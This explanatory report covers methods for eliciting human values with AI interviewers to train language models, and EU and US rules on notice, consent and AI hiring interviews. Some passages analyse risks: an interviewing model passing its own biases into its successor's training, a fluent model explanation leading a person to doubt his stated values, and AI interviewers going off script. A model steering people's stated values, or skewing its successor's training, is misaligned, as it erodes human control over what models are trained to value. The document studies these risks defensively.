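A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on data about how it should behave. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe three main kinds of such data in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The first is examples of good replies for the model to imitate. The second is rankings of replies by people's preferences. Developers commonly use these rankings to train a second model that scores replies, then adjust the language model until its replies score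 highly. The third is written principles, which a language model uses to compare replies, replacing most of the human comparisons.

An interview could produce example answers, comparisons between answers, or principles for training an AI. Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that nurses can ask for advice, and a nurse writes, "A colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. Nobody was hurt, and they've asked me to keep quiet. What should I do?" An AI interviewer could collect example answers by asking other nurses what they would say. It could also show them two replies and ask which is better and why, or ask about a time they faced a similar choice and draft a principle from the story.

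Ordinary pairwise ratings record only the choice, not the reason for it. Suppose two nurses prefer the same reply, one because it protects patients and the other because it is short. The scoring model gets identical data from both. The nurses would disagree if the next pair set a short, careless reply against a long, careful one, but their earlier ratings wouldn't show this. Enough further ratings would reveal which nurse values safety and which values brevity, but an interviewer could find out by asking them why they chose the reply.

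### Questioning people, then predicting their judgments

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can predict a person's judgments after questioning them. Each of the 388 participants described which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. One invented case was about stealing bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. Other participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences, with the same time limit. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles. One group got random articles and the other got a deliberately varied selection.

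Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had said or written and estimated the probability that they would answer "yes" to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's real answer, so an estimate of 0.8 for "yes" scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers also measured the improvement minute by minute, to reward methods that learned quickly.

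Questioning people generally gave better predictions than having no information. The gain was statistically significant in the article and bread tasks, but in the email address task only when GPT-4 invented cases. Questioning did better than the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons when speed counted and in six of ten when it didn't. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task. People found being questioned no more mentally demanding than writing.

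On the moral task, which matters most for gathering values, no kind of question did significantly better than the paragraphs people wrote. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Stealing bread is also a narrow subject that people may be able to cover fairly well by themselves. After seeing the test cases, people who had written about bread lowered their rating of how well they had covered the issues from 5.4 to 4.8 out of 7, compared with a drop from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles.

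The email task shows why a developer shouldn't just collect the rules people state. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer that tests a rule on a few cases can find such exceptions before the rule becomes training data.

### Choosing the most informative question

Li and colleagues just told GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could. A system could instead calculate which question that is. Suppose it has several hypotheses about what a person values, each with a probability p. Its uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

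H = −Σ p log₂ p

The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it:

gain(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a | q) × H(after answer a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, and P(a | q) is the probability of each.

One hypothesis is that the person excuses stealing bread when the thief is starving, and another is that they excuse it when the owner won't miss the loaf. If these are the only two possibilities and are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Asking about a starving man who steals from a huge supermarket would give an information gain of 0, because both hypotheses predict that the person would excuse him.

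It could also ask about a starving man who steals from a family with little food. Suppose 90% of people who care about the thief's need would say yes, but only 10% of those who care about the owner's loss would. Either answer raises the probability of one hypothesis from 50% to 90%, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. This is the better question because it gains 0.53 bits.

The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Someone who thinks theft is always wrong would answer "no" to the second question, and the system would become 90% sure that they care about the owner's loss. An open question may be less efficient for deciding between two hypotheses, but it can reveal one that isn't on the list. Information gained can also be useless if the AI would give the same advice under either hypothesis in every situation it will face.

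There is little evidence yet that calculating which questions to ask works better than prompting a language model to choose them. When Li and colleagues used a language model to simulate participants, picking the articles whose labels the system was most uncertain about worked about as well as picking articles at random.

### From a story to a moral graph

Even if a hospital can predict one nurse's judgments well, it still needs a way to decide what to do when nurses disagree. Klingefjord and colleagues developed moral graph elicitation to combine the values of many people. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, if you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend, looking for one that suits an intimate conversation reflects what you value, while checking that it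 is open is only practical.

The process has five steps:

1. The participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider when it replies.
2. GPT-4 interviews them. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it themselves, or whom they admire for doing so.
3. The system turns the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit it.
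4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that context only. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, then ranks the values.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if it clarifies what was really important about the old value, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.

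Suppose the interviews about the wrong dose produce three cards. *Loyalty* looks for ways to spare the colleague blame. *Safety* looks for signs that the same mistake could harm the next patient. *Shared learning* looks for ways to report the error that help the ward without shaming anyone. The hospital shows 100 nurses a story about someone who moves from *Loyalty* to *Safety*, and 80 say the person became wiser. For a move from *Safety* to *Shared learning*, 60 say so. The graph is then

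*Loyalty* → *Safety* → *Shared learning*

*Safety* would come first in a simple vote count, with 80 votes. In PageRank, an arrow from one value to another raises the second value's score, and raises it more if the first value has a high score. With the usual settings and equal weight for each arrow, *Loyalty* scores 0.18, *Safety* 0.34 and *Shared learning* 0.47. *Shared learning* comes first because people judged it wiser than *Safety*, which they had already judged wiser than *Loyalty*.

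This works only if people who judge one value wiser than a second, and the second wiser than a third, would also judge the first wiser than the third. No nurse compared *Loyalty* with *Shared learning* directly. If most thought *Loyalty* wiser, the arrows would form a circle with no clear winner.

### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The participants considered three questions, from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small loop of arrows, which they ignored.

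About 89% of participants felt well represented. When people saw their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. The process also got better ratings than two consultations on pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements.

The trial offers some evidence that values held by people with relevant experience can move up the ranking. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more participants gave their judgments, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is one value in one scenario, and only about 13 people with that experience had expressed it.

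Participants were about as likely to choose a value from a different scenario (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values generalize to new situations. The result could also mean that some cards are broad enough to suit almost any conversation, which would undermine the claim that they give a model precise guidance. Finding out would require training a model on the graph, which the researchers had not yet done.

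### The chatbot's part in wording the values

Besides asking the questions, GPT-4 worded the cards, named the contexts, chose which values to pair and wrote the stories. Participants could edit their own cards, but as with any AI summary, they could also approve wording that wasn't their own.

The stories are a bigger problem because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Asking participants whether it was one comes close to asking a leading question. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' chats.

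A simple test would be to have half the nurses read about someone who moves from *Safety* to *Shared learning*, and the other half about someone who moves the opposite way. If most nurses in both groups say the person became wiser, the arrows come from the way the stories are told.

### Whether people recognise their values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied what happens when a model infers people's values from casual conversation and shows them the result. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, and a language model filled it in for each of them based on their chats.

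The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 30% of the model's scores matched the person's exactly and 64% were within a point. Two random answers would match 17% of the time and be within a point 44% of the time, so the model had learned something, but not much. When participants saw both charts without labels, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own answers. One of the other five admitted misreading some of the questions.

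Participants also rated answers an AI wrote as if it were them, on subjects such as wealth and love. When the ratings were converted to percentages, answers based on their chats scored 77% for sounding like them, and answers based only on their questionnaire results scored 73%. Answers based on random values scored 51%, perhaps because an agreeable, general reply suits almost anyone. A developer who asks people "Does this sound like you?" should therefore include random profiles for comparison.

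The model sometimes gave a value a low score because it hadn't come up in the conversation. It scored one participant 2 out of 6 for caring about national security, which he had never discussed, while he had given himself 5. After reading the model's explanation, he started to doubt his own answer, saying "I just don't think about it." An interviewer with a guide can avoid such low scores by asking about every value it will score, but it can't stop a fluent explanation from making people doubt their own answers. Such explanations may do more harm when the results go into training data.

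Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this partly as a warning, because a system that seems to understand people can more easily deceive them. The participants all came through personal and professional networks, so the proportions could be quite different in other groups.

### Public input into OpenAI's principles

AI companies rarely explain who chooses the values they train their models to follow. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents about six families of models from five companies. In them, all five companies aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful models, but they often left unclear who had made that decision and seldom said which aim takes priority when they conflict.

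The best-documented recent attempt to involve the public is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). It concerned the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four replies to each, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria.

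To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

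OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method did not, that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, and could not have learned this from the rankings alone.

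OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on generating political content. In its review, OpenAI also weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging a single reply, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

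In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is unclear whether public input shaped the five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries itself. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

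The 2025 project used rankings with written reasons, not interviews. No developer seems to have published a case of AI interviews changing its model's principles, even though Anthropic has analysed 80,508 such interviews.

### Values that form during the interview

The best argument for interviews is that people mean different things by the same word. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can refer to several values. One person pays attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how their words could be misunderstood, and a third to whether what they say feels true to themselves. If all three said only "be honest", training a model on those words alone would lose these differences. Context matters too, since a nurse who wants blunt advice about a drug dose may not want it about a dying patient.

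However, the nurse may not have had such a precise value before the interviewer asked for one. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that values depend on the situation and that people are often guided by values they can't put into words. They asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when an AI's reply didn't fit. The researchers mostly recorded unexpected replies and breakdowns in a task or a social exchange, rather than violations of an abstract principle. They might not have mentioned these problems in an interview beforehand.

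Earlier experiments found that interviews can also change opinions. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the final judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no difference, but the groups were small, and comparing averages would miss changes that cancelled each other out.

For Klingefjord and colleagues, changing people's answers is part of the purpose of the interview, because they want to capture what people learn about their values. That aim is reasonable if the developer discloses that it is training on people's considered values, not the ones they arrived with. The developer should also check that a different interviewer would have led people to the same values. If one model's interviews with nurses yield *Safety* and another's yield *Loyalty* from similar nurses, neither result is a good basis for training.

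### Combining values needs a rule

A model can have only one default reply to a question, so somebody has to decide how to combine people's values. Suppose the hospital also wants an AI to plan its shifts and asks 60 day nurses and 40 night nurses which principles they approve of:

| Principle | Day nurses | Night nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the longest-serving nurses choose first | 54 | 8 | 62 |
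| Divide unpopular shifts equally | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Ask about each nurse's life at home before deciding | 15 | 10 | 25 |

A simple vote picks seniority. Bridging, which favors principles with support across different groups, picks equal division because 60% of each group approves of it. A moral graph could pick the third principle if most nurses who read a story about it judged it wiser than the other two. The same opinions could therefore produce three different AIs, depending on the method.

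Anthropic and its partners used pol.is in 2023 to gather principles for a model, favouring statements with broad support. One resulting principle, "The AI should always do the right thing", is something everyone can agree with, but it doesn't tell a model how to act. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such methods also lose what people have learned from experience by averaging their views.

Their own rule isn't neutral either, because it gives more influence to people whose values make a persuasive card and story, both of which GPT-4 writes. It also can't settle a plain conflict of interest. If two nurses both want Christmas off, finding a wiser value won't let both of them have it. The researchers accept this limit and suggest voting or separate models for such cases. OpenAI focused on preferences its participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

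### When a model helps to train its successor

If a model conducts the interviews that supply its successor's values, its own leanings could pass into the next model. Let v be the public's average position on some question, mₜ the leaning of the current model, and w the share of the gap between them that the interviews pick up from the interviewer. If the next model learns exactly what the interviews record, then

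mₜ₊₁ = v + w(mₜ − v)

Suppose the public's average is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the first model leans towards 60, and w is 0.2. The first model's interviews record 52, so the second model leans towards 52. The second model's interviews record 50.4. The original bias fades because each round of interviews brings in new information from people.

The danger comes from a bias that enters again in every round, for instance from the text that all the models learn from. If each round adds b points, the models settle at

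v + b/(1 − w)

With b at 4 and w at 0.2, the models end up at 55. If the interviewer has a lot of influence, with w at 0.8, they end up at 70. The public's views, v, may also drift towards the models' position, since people talk to these models every day. Later interviews would then record the shifted views as what people really want.

Nobody seems to have measured w or b over successive models, but the ingredients already exist. OpenAI warns that the model it used to interpret its Spec had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values to a moral graph for people to check. People would then be judging moral arguments from a system that argues far better than they do.

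### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have proposed several safeguards, most of which remain untested:

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Let people edit their value statements, and keep a trail from each value to the people behind it | About 89% felt well represented in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, but nobody tested whether editing or the trail catches mistakes |
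| Compare the inferred values with a separate questionnaire | Yun and colleagues found clear gaps this way, including values the model had missed |
| Predict people's judgments on new cases | Worked for articles in the study by Li and colleagues, with no significant advantage over a written paragraph on morality |
| Use real stories instead of generated ones | Proposed by Klingefjord and colleagues, untested |
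| Repeat the analysis with different models | Recommended by OpenAI for its ranking model, untested |
| Ask participants about the final principles and their effects | OpenAI says this is needed to establish what people meant, but has not done it |
| Let users correct the model's values while they use it | Arzberger and colleagues collected design ideas from 12 researchers, but built no system |

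Using a different company's model for the interviews would only partly break the feedback loop, because the two models may share a bias. A better check would be to give a small random group of participants a plain form instead of an interview.

The most useful experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on interviews and the other on ordinary ratings that cost the same to collect. New participants would then choose between the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. Nurses could compare two versions of the hospital's assistant this way in an afternoon, and they would be judging its advice instead of a description of their values.

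## Rules on notice, consent and hiring

Suppose the hospital's nurses open a chat that begins, "Hi, I'm Sam, and I'd like to hear about your new schedule." A nurse might want to know whether Sam is a person, who will keep the transcript, whether anyone will score the answers, and whether a human could do the interview instead. These questions correspond to four duties: notice, consent to recording and reuse, explanation, and access to a human alternative. An interviewer can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. The rules are clearest for notice and weakest for access to a human.

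### Notice in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

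People must get the notice no later than the first interaction. A chatbot can give it in its opening message, and a voice system at the start of the call. The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, a special tone, or a vague word like "assistant", so "Hi, I'm Sam" would fail. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in longer conversations where people may be vulnerable or distressed, which could easily include an interview with new parents about a difficult birth. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

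No notice is required when the AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to situations with "almost no doubt left". If the general public will use a system, its provider can't rely on the exception just because most people may recognize a chatbot without a label. The Commission does accept the exception for an internal assistant used by trained staff who know it is an AI. The hospital might therefore argue that its nurses don't need a notice, but adding a one-sentence notice would be much easier than defending that position.

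The provider has to build in the notice. A hospital that builds its own interviewer and runs it under its own name is a provider, even if another company's model writes the questions. If the hospital buys a finished product, the vendor is the provider.

The Act has a separate exclusion for AI systems built solely for scientific research and used for nothing else. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human, which would be pointless if participants were told they were talking to an AI. An interviewer that a university builds only for its own studies may also qualify. A commercial platform that also runs customer interviews would not, and neither would the university's system once an employer started using it to screen applicants. Research ethics and data protection law still apply to excluded studies.

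A researcher may need to give a second notice if software infers respondents' emotions from their voices, as it did in Deng and colleagues' study of homeowners. The Act requires anyone who uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it. It generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

### When a person asks the AI's questions

An AI can also work behind a human interviewer, suggesting follow-up questions that the human reads out. The Commission doesn't count this as direct interaction as long as a person properly reviews what the AI writes and remains the one talking to the respondent, so respondents in these interviews have no right to notice under Article 50(1). It isn't enough that a human could step in.

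*Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explores whether respondents should be told anyway, through a study of 17 people with experience of qualitative research. Each led an interview on a topic of their choice, with one researcher playing the respondent and another acting as co-interviewer. The co-interviewer typed the respondent's answers into GPT-4o, requested one to three follow-up questions and chose whether to ask one, sometimes after editing it. AI questions came up occasionally in some sessions, and at regular intervals or several in a row in others.

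The participants first judged the co-interviewer's questions without knowing that a model had written them. The researchers then told them and asked about trust, ethics and responsibility. Participants thought it ethically necessary to tell interviewees about the AI, but feared that doing so would damage rapport. One doubted that people with very private experiences would still trust the interviewer with an AI nearby, even if they were anonymous.

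Some participants worried about offensive questions, and about people who don't know how to talk to an AI. One called an AI questioning a human "very impolite and disrespectful". Two others thought that an AI following good guidelines might make fewer mistakes than a person, especially if a human could intervene. One participant would have felt at fault for the errors of a model built specially for interviews, but considered errors normal in a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a research team that puts a system into service under its own name is responsible for notice, whichever model it uses.

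The study is better at identifying concerns than at showing how likely they are. No real respondent took part, a researcher filtered every AI question, and the participants were mostly imagining what could go wrong. Ten of the 17 participants were novices, and only two had published more than three qualitative papers. The paper also doesn't report whether participants rated the questions lower after learning their source. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the new questions, because the second discussion covered different subjects from the first.

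An interviewer who uses a hidden AI assistant should disclose it in the consent form. If the respondent's words go to an outside company's model, data protection law will usually require the researcher to name that company, or at least say what kind of company it is.

### Where the transcript goes

The European Commission treats the AI Act's notice that people are dealing with an AI as separate from the information they must get under data protection law (in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR). For example, telling a nurse that Sam is an AI doesn't tell them who will keep what they say.

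Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the nurses' data. It must tell them what the interviews are for, who will receive their data, how long it will keep the data, and whether the data will leave the European Economic Area. A company that runs the model on the hospital's behalf is a processor, and it needs a contract that limits it to the hospital's instructions. If the company handles the data outside the area, such as in the United States, the transfer also needs a recognized legal basis.

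But if the model provider wants to train its own models on the transcripts, it would be using the data for its own purposes and would need its own legal basis. The nurses would have to know about this reuse and should be asked about it separately, because someone may be happy to help improve the hospital's schedule but not a company's product.

Consent to take part in a study is separate from consent under the GDPR, which is valid only if people can freely refuse. Nurses may not feel free to refuse their employer, so a hospital interviewing its own nurses would probably need a different legal basis for processing their data, while still letting them decline the interview. Answers about health need extra protection, even if the interview guide never mentions health. For example, a nurse might say that night shifts have worsened their depression.

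Running the model on the researcher's own server, as Guven and colleagues did, means one fewer party receives the data, but the researcher then has to keep the server secure. AAPOR notes that open models can shift more of this work to researchers, whereas a contract with a commercial provider can limit what the provider does with the data. AAPOR considers the use of consumer AI products a particular reason to tell respondents, because the provider may keep the data or train on them. The same concern applies to studies in which people run the interview through their own chatbot accounts.

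The EU has already passed amendments to the AI Act and is considering separate changes to the GDPR. The GDPR changes were still a proposal on 1 July 2026, when the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement had delayed a vote by the member states.

### Job interviews in the European Union

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, including systems meant "to evaluate candidates" (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Makers of high-risk systems and employers who use them have extra obligations. For example, an employer will have to tell applicants that it is using such a system to make or assist a decision about them. This is in addition to any notice that they are talking to an AI, but one message can include both.

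The European Commission's *Employment* includes among its high-risk examples a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for the next stage. A system that only schedules interviews is exempt because it does a narrow procedural task that doesn't affect who gets selected.

An AI that asks the questions but leaves the scoring to a recruiter, like the one in the Philippine hiring experiment, falls between these examples. Its maker could argue that it only collects information, but it also chooses the follow-up questions, and a recruiter can't credit applicants for experience that the AI never asked about. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the draft's main test is whether the system materially influences the decision, even if a human formally makes it. An interviewer that can end a conversation early because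 an applicant seems unsuitable would probably meet that test. An employer would be wise to assume that any AI interviewer whose transcripts decide who advances is high-risk.

The high-risk rules for employment systems don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't cover the notice requirement for systems that talk to people. Employers in the EU must therefore already make sure applicants know the interviewer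 is an AI, but they have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules.

The delay also affects the right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this right depends on the high-risk category, applicants probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

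Even then, the right in Article 86 will not help applicants prepare, because it applies only after a decision. Applicants who don't know what a system looks for may exaggerate to cover every possibility, as they did in the experiment by Lakhiwal and colleagues. An employer that explains its criteria before the interview would do more for applicants than the article requires, and might get more honest answers.

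The AI Act gives applicants no general right to a human interviewer. The GDPR comes closer by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention. This means a human has to reconsider the decision, but the employer could still have an AI ask all the questions.

### Telephone calls and hiring in the United States

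No general federal law in the United States requires an AI interviewer to disclose that it is an AI. However, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in an emergency. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The rule isn't limited to sales calls, so a university could break it by having an AI interviewer call random mobile numbers without consent.

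A person has to consent before an AI interviewer calls, so asking at the start of the call would be too late. Leybzon and colleagues used a much safer design, calling panel members who had chosen telephone surveys and hadn't opted out of automated ones. In 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A court could therefore still disagree with the commission about AI voices, but a researcher would be unwise to count on it. Some states, including California, also require everyone on a confidential call to consent to any recording.

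For job interviews, the main rules come from states and cities:

| Law | Applies since | What it covers | What applicants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | January 2020 | AI analysis of videos that applicants record | Notice, an explanation of how the AI works and what it evaluates, a request for consent, and deletion on request |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | January 2026 | AI in recruitment, hiring and promotion | Notice, and a ban on AI use with discriminatory effects |
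| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Tools whose scores or rankings replace or substantially assist a hiring decision | Ten business days' notice, a list of the qualities assessed, and a published bias audit |

The Illinois video law comes closest to covering all four duties, but it applies only to recorded videos that an AI analyses, so it wouldn't obviously cover a telephone interviewer whose transcripts only a human assesses. It forbids employers from using AI to evaluate applicants who refuse consent, but doesn't require them to interview those applicants some other way.

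New York City's law also depends on scoring. Under the city's rules, a tool that only transcribes interviews isn't covered. Employers have to tell applicants how to request an alternative selection process, but don't have to provide one, so an applicant could still have to choose between the AI and giving up on the job. Someone with a disability has a stronger claim to an alternative, because federal law requires reasonable accommodation, which could mean a human interviewer or a text chat instead of a call.

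In October 2025, California brought in regulations that apply its existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems, including ones that analyse an applicant's voice or facial expressions. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law entitling rejected applicants to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where feasible. Legislators postponed its start in 2025, from February to June 2026, to give themselves time to revise it. Employers can't rely on the 2024 version without checking the law's current text and start date.

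Few legal disputes have concerned interviews specifically. The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that screens applications. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants allege that a video interview company collected their facial measurements without the consent that Illinois requires for biometric data. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She had asked for human captioning in a HireVue video interview, didn't get it, and later received feedback that she should practise "active listening". HireVue denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment. The dispute shows why notice matters even after a rejection, since applicants can hardly tell which law to invoke if they don't know what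 the software did.

### What professional codes ask of researchers

Research interviews fall outside hiring law, so professional codes matter more. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, bars researchers from unnecessarily misleading participants and requires them to answer participants' questions about the research truthfully. Researchers must also report what they used AI for and at which steps humans checked it, and publish interview scripts and any instructions to chatbots. A study that publishes only its main questions, as Anthropic did with its 80,508 interviews, wouldn't meet that standard.

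The AAPOR task force's voluntary guidance recommends telling respondents in plain language why the researchers are using AI, whether a human oversees it, how it might affect the interpretation of answers, and what happens to the data. For low-risk uses, such as transcription that a human reviews, a sentence in the consent form can be enough. For an AI interviewer, the guidance recommends a clearly labelled section or a separate consent question, with a chance to opt out "when feasible". NORC's *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research* likewise calls for human oversight, and for using AI only where it suits the task.

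An opt-out is harder to offer in a large study than in a small one. A researcher who planned 5,000 AI interviews can't find human interviewers for 500 of them at short notice, but could offer a static form with the same main questions. The researcher should analyse those answers separately, because people disclose different things on a form than in an interview.

### Telling people afterwards

Telling people that their interviewer is an AI can change the behaviour a researcher wants to study. They may shorten their answers, hold something back or hang up. Could the researcher tell them afterwards instead?

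AAPOR accepts delayed disclosure of AI use in some cases, for example when a study tests whether people can recognize an AI. The risks must be minimal, the researcher may not deceive people about possible harms, and the reason for the delay must be documented. The researcher then debriefs participants by explaining what really happened. Zhang and colleagues used this approach when they told participants about GPT-4o only halfway through the discussion. An ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers sent none of the participants' interview answers to the model.

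If a respondent asks about something that could bias the results, AAPOR's code lets the researcher reply that some information can't be revealed. By that standard, an AI interviewer could decline to say whether it is human, but could not falsely claim to be. In the EU, outside the research exclusion, even declining would break the rules, because the system must disclose that it is an AI when asked.

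For most research, delayed notice is also bad science. Suppose the hospital wants to know how nurses will respond to an AI interviewer that it plans to use every year. If it hides the AI in the trial, it will learn how nurses talk to someone they might think is a colleague, and those results may no longer apply once the nurses know. Delay makes sense mainly when the study is testing the effect of telling people that the interviewer is an AI.

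Debriefing can also undo the benefit of delaying notice. Suppose 100 nurses have the interview without notice and 20 of them admit to an unreported error. Afterwards they learn that Sam was an AI and that they can withdraw their transcripts. Ten do, including eight of the 20 who admitted an error. The rate falls from 20% to 12 out of 90, or 13%, because the people with the most to lose are the most likely to withdraw. Refusing to let them withdraw would protect the data but not the nurses who had been misled. A researcher should therefore offer withdrawal, report how many people used it and avoid this design for sensitive topics.

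A compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that they will talk to either a person or an AI and will find out which at the end. People who object can then decline to take part, and nobody is deceived. But everyone will look for signs of a machine, so their behaviour still won't be entirely natural. This arrangement also wouldn't satisfy the AI Act unless the study fell under the research exclusion.

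### Consent to questions nobody has written yet

An AI interviewer writes its follow-up questions during the conversation, so a consent form can't describe them all in advance, as it can for a questionnaire. Respondents can only agree to a subject and a set of limits. Human interviewers improvise too, but they can notice that someone has gone quiet and drop the subject. AAPOR warns that AI interviewers may go off script or mishandle sensitive topics with no human watching.

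Suppose a nurse agrees to talk about the new schedule and says that exhaustion once led to a mistake. "What happened?" is a neutral probe that follows the usual rules of interviewing. But the answer may give the hospital grounds for disciplining the nurse and reveal details about a patient who hasn't consented. The nurse had neither in mind when agreeing to discuss shifts.

The researcher can make the consent more specific and ask for it again when the subject changes. The form could list the topics the AI may probe and those it must avoid, such as errors involving patients. If a respondent brings up a forbidden topic, the AI could say that it won't ask about it and remind them who will read the transcript. If the study needs such accounts, the AI should ask permission before going further and offer to skip the subject. At the end, respondents should be able to read the transcript and delete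 parts of it.

These limits have to be built into the software, not just promised on the form. For example, the software could check each probe against the list before the respondent sees it.

When an AI conducts the interviews, an ethics committee can no longer tell from the interview guide what respondents will be asked. The committee could request the full prompt, the list of forbidden topics and a few dozen test transcripts in which researchers play respondents who become upset, confess to something or name a colleague. It should also approve the exact model. If the provider replaces the model during the study, the new one may ask questions that neither the committee nor the respondents agreed to, so the researchers should repeat the tests before anyone else takes part.
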